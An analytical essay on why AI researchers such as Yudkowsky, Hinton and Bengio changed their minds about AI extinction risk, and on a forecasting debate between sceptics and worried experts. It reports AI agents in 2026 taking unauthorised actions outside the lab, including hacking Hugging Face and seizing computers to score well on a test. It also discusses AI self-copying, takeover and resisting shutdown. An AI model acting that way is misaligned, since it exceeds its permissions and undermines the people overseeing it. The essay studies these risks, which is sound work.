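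In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, to speed up the development of AI. He soon began to study how to give an AI good values, but only as a backup in case his moral theory was wrong. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been mistaken, then 20%, but each time he found a new justification for much the same plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up his 1997 plan for building AI in 2002, after trying to write a science-fiction story. As he explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, two very different processes that both produce complicated designs. For the story, he invented a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thinking. He then saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities, which need not be good. He concluded that the AI he had proposed would have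 wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

He also had to feel that the danger was real. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compares his younger self to a teenager who knows that car crashes happen but doesn't wear a seat belt. He had listed the risk of a fundamental mistake in his arguments without feeling that "Nature was allowed to kill me". Stopping was also socially hard because people at AGI conferences respected those who were ready to write code and had little patience with anyone who admitted they didn't know how to build AGI safely.

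Yudkowsky suspects that many AGI researchers find it easier to imagine a rival beating them than their own project killing everyone. He admits that it's risky to say what other people are thinking, but his own experience led him to an objection to the race argument. He realized that even the most careful project could fail, because a project can be better than its competitors and still not be good enough.

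No new AI system prompted Eliezer Yudkowsky's change of mind. He wrote about it six years later and says he isn't sure of the order of events. A reader who remembered the period thought most of it had happened about a year earlier than he said. Yudkowsky has since gone much further. In 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares.

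### Hinton and the advantages of being digital

Hinton worked on neural networks for about 50 years, and for 49 of them believed brains were better than artificial networks. In early 2023, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023).

Geoffrey Hinton described what had changed his mind in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He was shocked that PaLM, a language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny, and he began to think that digital intelligence might be a better kind than ours. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told a conference that May that the language models of the time had far fewer connections than the brain, which has about 100 trillion, yet knew perhaps a thousand times as much as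 any one person.

Hinton's explanation is that identical copies of a model can share what they learn, so thousands of copies can each study different data and all gain the same knowledge. People have to explain things to one another in words, which is slow. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Bengio finds this argument convincing and puts the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, passing on one gigabyte would take six and a half years of nonstop talking, compared with about eight seconds over a fast internet connection.

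Hinton's argument about hardware is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people, but it doesn't show that AI would harm them. To argue that it would, he relied on instrumental convergence and an argument from evolution. If several AGIs existed, he said, the one that made the most copies of itself would replace the others, and being nice to humans might not help it do so. The argument from evolution is weaker than the one about hardware, because people currently decide which models to copy and choose ones that are useful to them. It would become stronger if AI could copy itself without permission.

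Hinton had worried about AI before 2023, but mainly about autonomous weapons and fake news. He said he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat" because it seemed distant and uncertain, while the benefits seemed certain. So he changed his mind about how capable AI would become and how soon. When The Spectator's interviewer pressed him for a probability, he said that people who know very little about a question with two possible answers should say 50%. That was more an admission of ignorance than a forecast, so the lower figure of 10% to 20% now associated with him doesn't show that he has become less worried.

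### What kept Bengio from worrying

Bengio knew the main arguments for about four years before they changed his mind. He read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which explains how AI could pursue something its makers didn't intend. He understood the argument but continued his work, "somehow looking the other way". He thought that human-level AI was decades or centuries away, that society would enjoy great benefits long before then, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems that didn't exist yet.

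When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its failures. GPT-4, released the following March, was better at reasoning, although its developers had probably kept much the same basic design and used more computing power and more or better data.

This mattered to Bengio because he had argued in his own papers that such systems lacked something needed for deliberate reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. If scale had already closed part of the gap and his method could close more, human-level AI might be near. He changed his estimate of how far away it was to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

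Bengio, who had worked on AI since 1986 and believed he was doing something good for humanity, found it painful to accept that AI might threaten it. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb". He argues that people want to see themselves as good, so they push such thoughts away or look for reassuring arguments. He often thought about his 20-month-old grandson, and on some days he wished he could go back to not worrying.

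Bengio's account may explain why some researchers know the arguments and stay calm. It also fits Field's experiment, in which a short passage by Russell made little difference to how worried people were. Bengio had read Russell's whole book, but he changed his mind only after ChatGPT. His experience can't show that other researchers are avoiding the truth, though. A sceptic could say that the shock of ChatGPT made him overreact, and Bengio himself warns that people on both sides, including him, may be biased.

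In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Bengio writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". This makes it less likely that he is simply biased towards alarm, because people more often talk themselves into conclusions they want than into ones they dislike.

### A specialist who became less worried

Between April and the end of May 2023, one specialist lowered their estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 60% to 30%. The specialist was an anonymous participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

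The specialist lowered their estimate partly because public awareness had shifted. Leading figures in AI had just signed a public statement, and the specialist thought countries and companies now seemed more likely to coordinate to slow down or stop. Two other worried participants lowered their estimates by less for similar reasons, one from 25% to 20% and the other from 21% to 18%.

All three had become more hopeful about how people would respond to AI, but none said that AI itself looked safer. Events since then have only partly supported that hope. Many more influential people now take the danger seriously, but the leading companies still haven't agreed on a point at which they would stop. Someone who became calmer in 2023 because a slowdown seemed likely may have had reason to worry again.

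### Eight weeks of argument

The project gave its participants an unusually good chance to change one another's minds. The 11 sceptics had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 forecasting tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 worried participants were safety researchers and other specialists. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

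The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the study, and the worried group 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried group |
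|---|---|---|
| Median before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| People who raised their estimate | 5 | 0 |
| People who lowered it | 4 | 6 |

The count of sceptics leaves out one who only corrected a typing error. The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. But three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the response of governments and the public, which was unrelated to the debate. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason.

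The sixth person had moved some probability from catastrophe to AI "takeover". The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as humanity dying out or collapsing, which meant at least a million years with fewer than a million people or an annual world economy below $1 trillion. An AI takeover that left billions of people living comfortably under AI rule wouldn't meet that definition, so the two outcomes were separate.

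The narrow definition doesn't explain most of the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The deadline mattered more. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including extreme unhappiness, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. So the sceptics also expected a serious chance of disaster, but over a much longer period.

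### What would move each side

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions whose answers might change people's estimates, mostly by 2030. The sceptics would become more worried if AI developed lethal technologies or was caught seeking power in harmful ways. The worried group mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go. Evidence that persuaded one group would therefore often not persuade the other.

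One of the best questions for changing minds on both sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would have worried the sceptics, who distrusted theory but took demonstrations seriously. If testers had found no such ability, the worried group would have been reassured, because AI would have improved for years without becoming dangerous in this way.

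Even a good question can't be expected to close a gap this large. A person's estimate today should equal the average of what they expect to think later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can't also think there is more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues give a similar example for a worried person at 25%, in which a very informative question might have a 20% chance of an answer that cuts the estimate to 6.2%. The other answer, four times as likely, would raise it to 29.7%, so the person would most likely become slightly more worried.

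Most of the questions remain open until 2030. The events of 2026 have probably made it more likely that the answer to the METR question will be yes, but an AI that breaks out of a test environment hasn't necessarily shown that it can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown.

In the earlier tournament, the experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to trust them less about the speed of AI progress. It is a weaker reason to doubt their estimate of the danger, because Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities would hardly have changed either group's view.

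That finding is compatible with Hinton and Bengio changing their minds because AI became more capable, since both had assumed that human-level AI was far away. The sceptics in the project already thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so another impressive model would only confirm what they expected. To become worried, they needed evidence about what AI would do with its abilities.

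Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people would assume their peers had seen important new evidence. If so, the first few respected people to change sides could influence many others, whether or not their reasons were good.

The debate's small effect isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on any subject. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, though many came to see more clearly where it applied.

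Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the result means. One suggested that worried people need longer arguments because they are predicting something that has never happened, while sceptics can point to history. Another thought this was probably right, but replied that a long argument that fails to persuade clever people with a good record of forecasting is probably not a good one. Both have a point. Most predictions of disaster have been wrong, which supports the sceptics, but they could have cited the same record just before the first disaster of a new kind.

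### What alarmed lab staff in 2026

In February 2026, Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported his post along with several resignations that week, including those of an OpenAI researcher who left over ethical concerns and an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry. Of these people, only Pham clearly said that his feelings about extinction had changed. His word "feel" recalls Bengio and Yudkowsky, who both accepted that the danger was possible before it affected them emotionally.

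Axios linked the warnings to signs that AI had begun to help build itself. OpenAI's latest model had helped with its own training, for example, and Anthropic's AI had built one of the company's products. But Axios reported that most people at these companies still expected to steer the technology without serious harm to society.

The summer's hacking incidents were more direct evidence of danger. Nolan reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions outside the lab, including an attack on Hugging Face, and that this frightened many of the labs' researchers. Samuel Marks at Anthropic stressed that "no one asked them to do this."

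These incidents came much closer than earlier experiments to what the sceptics had said would change their minds. The agents took control of computers without authorization because this helped them with a task, much as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. But they were trying to do well on a test, and nothing suggests that they were seeking lasting power or could have kept it. A sceptic could reasonably worry more about how companies test AI without worrying much more about extinction.

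### More fear or more openness?

More researchers are speaking publicly about extinction, but there is little evidence that researchers in general have become more afraid of it. Public warnings can multiply without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 lab researchers have feared a catastrophe for years. If the share willing to say so in public rises from 1% to 50%, the number giving warnings rises from 10 to 500.

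Speaking out has probably become easier. The heads of the main labs have themselves called for the option to slow down, and more than 1,300 employees signed the July letter, so each took less risk than the first person to speak out.

Surveys can't settle whether researchers have changed their minds. The median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023, even after ChatGPT's release, and no later round seems to have been published. Nolan notes that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is close to the one researchers gave in 2022 for losing control of AI, though Hubinger's covers the next ten years and theirs had no time limit.

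Opinion among people who were already worried also seems fairly stable. The worried group's median estimate was 25% in April 2023. The 59 safety leaders who gave estimates in February 2026 had the same median, although they were judging a broader outcome that included permanent disempowerment, which should have made their figure higher. The two groups were made up of different people, but if specialists had become much more pessimistic in those three years, you would expect the second median to be higher than the first.

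Both surveys came before the summer of 2026, so they can't show how researchers reacted to the incidents. The best evidence would come from asking the same researchers the same question every year.

### Why the same progress reassures some people

According to Nolan, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time. They also hope that such models will work out how to make their successors safe. Marks, however, says that the same models can hack into companies, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

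Both can be right about the facts. Suppose a new model acts against its users' wishes in one task out of 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 for the old model, but can do 100 times as much damage when it does. It fails a tenth as often but does ten times as much damage per task on average. The executives acknowledge that failures by more powerful models can be more serious. Whether someone finds the new model reassuring depends on whether they pay more attention to how often it fails or to how much damage it does.

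People also interpret the same event according to what they already believe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of learning that an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically counts as resistance. The same news could therefore move their estimates further apart.

Two people can also agree on the probability and still react differently. Bengio recalls a disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939, when a nuclear chain reaction was only a possibility. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the cautious thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Fermi was being careful not to claim too much, as a scientist should, while Szilard was being careful as someone who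 had to decide what to do.

Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project thought like Szilard. One said a 1% risk was a high risk. Another said governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. These sceptics could want much of the same caution as the worried group without accepting its numbers.
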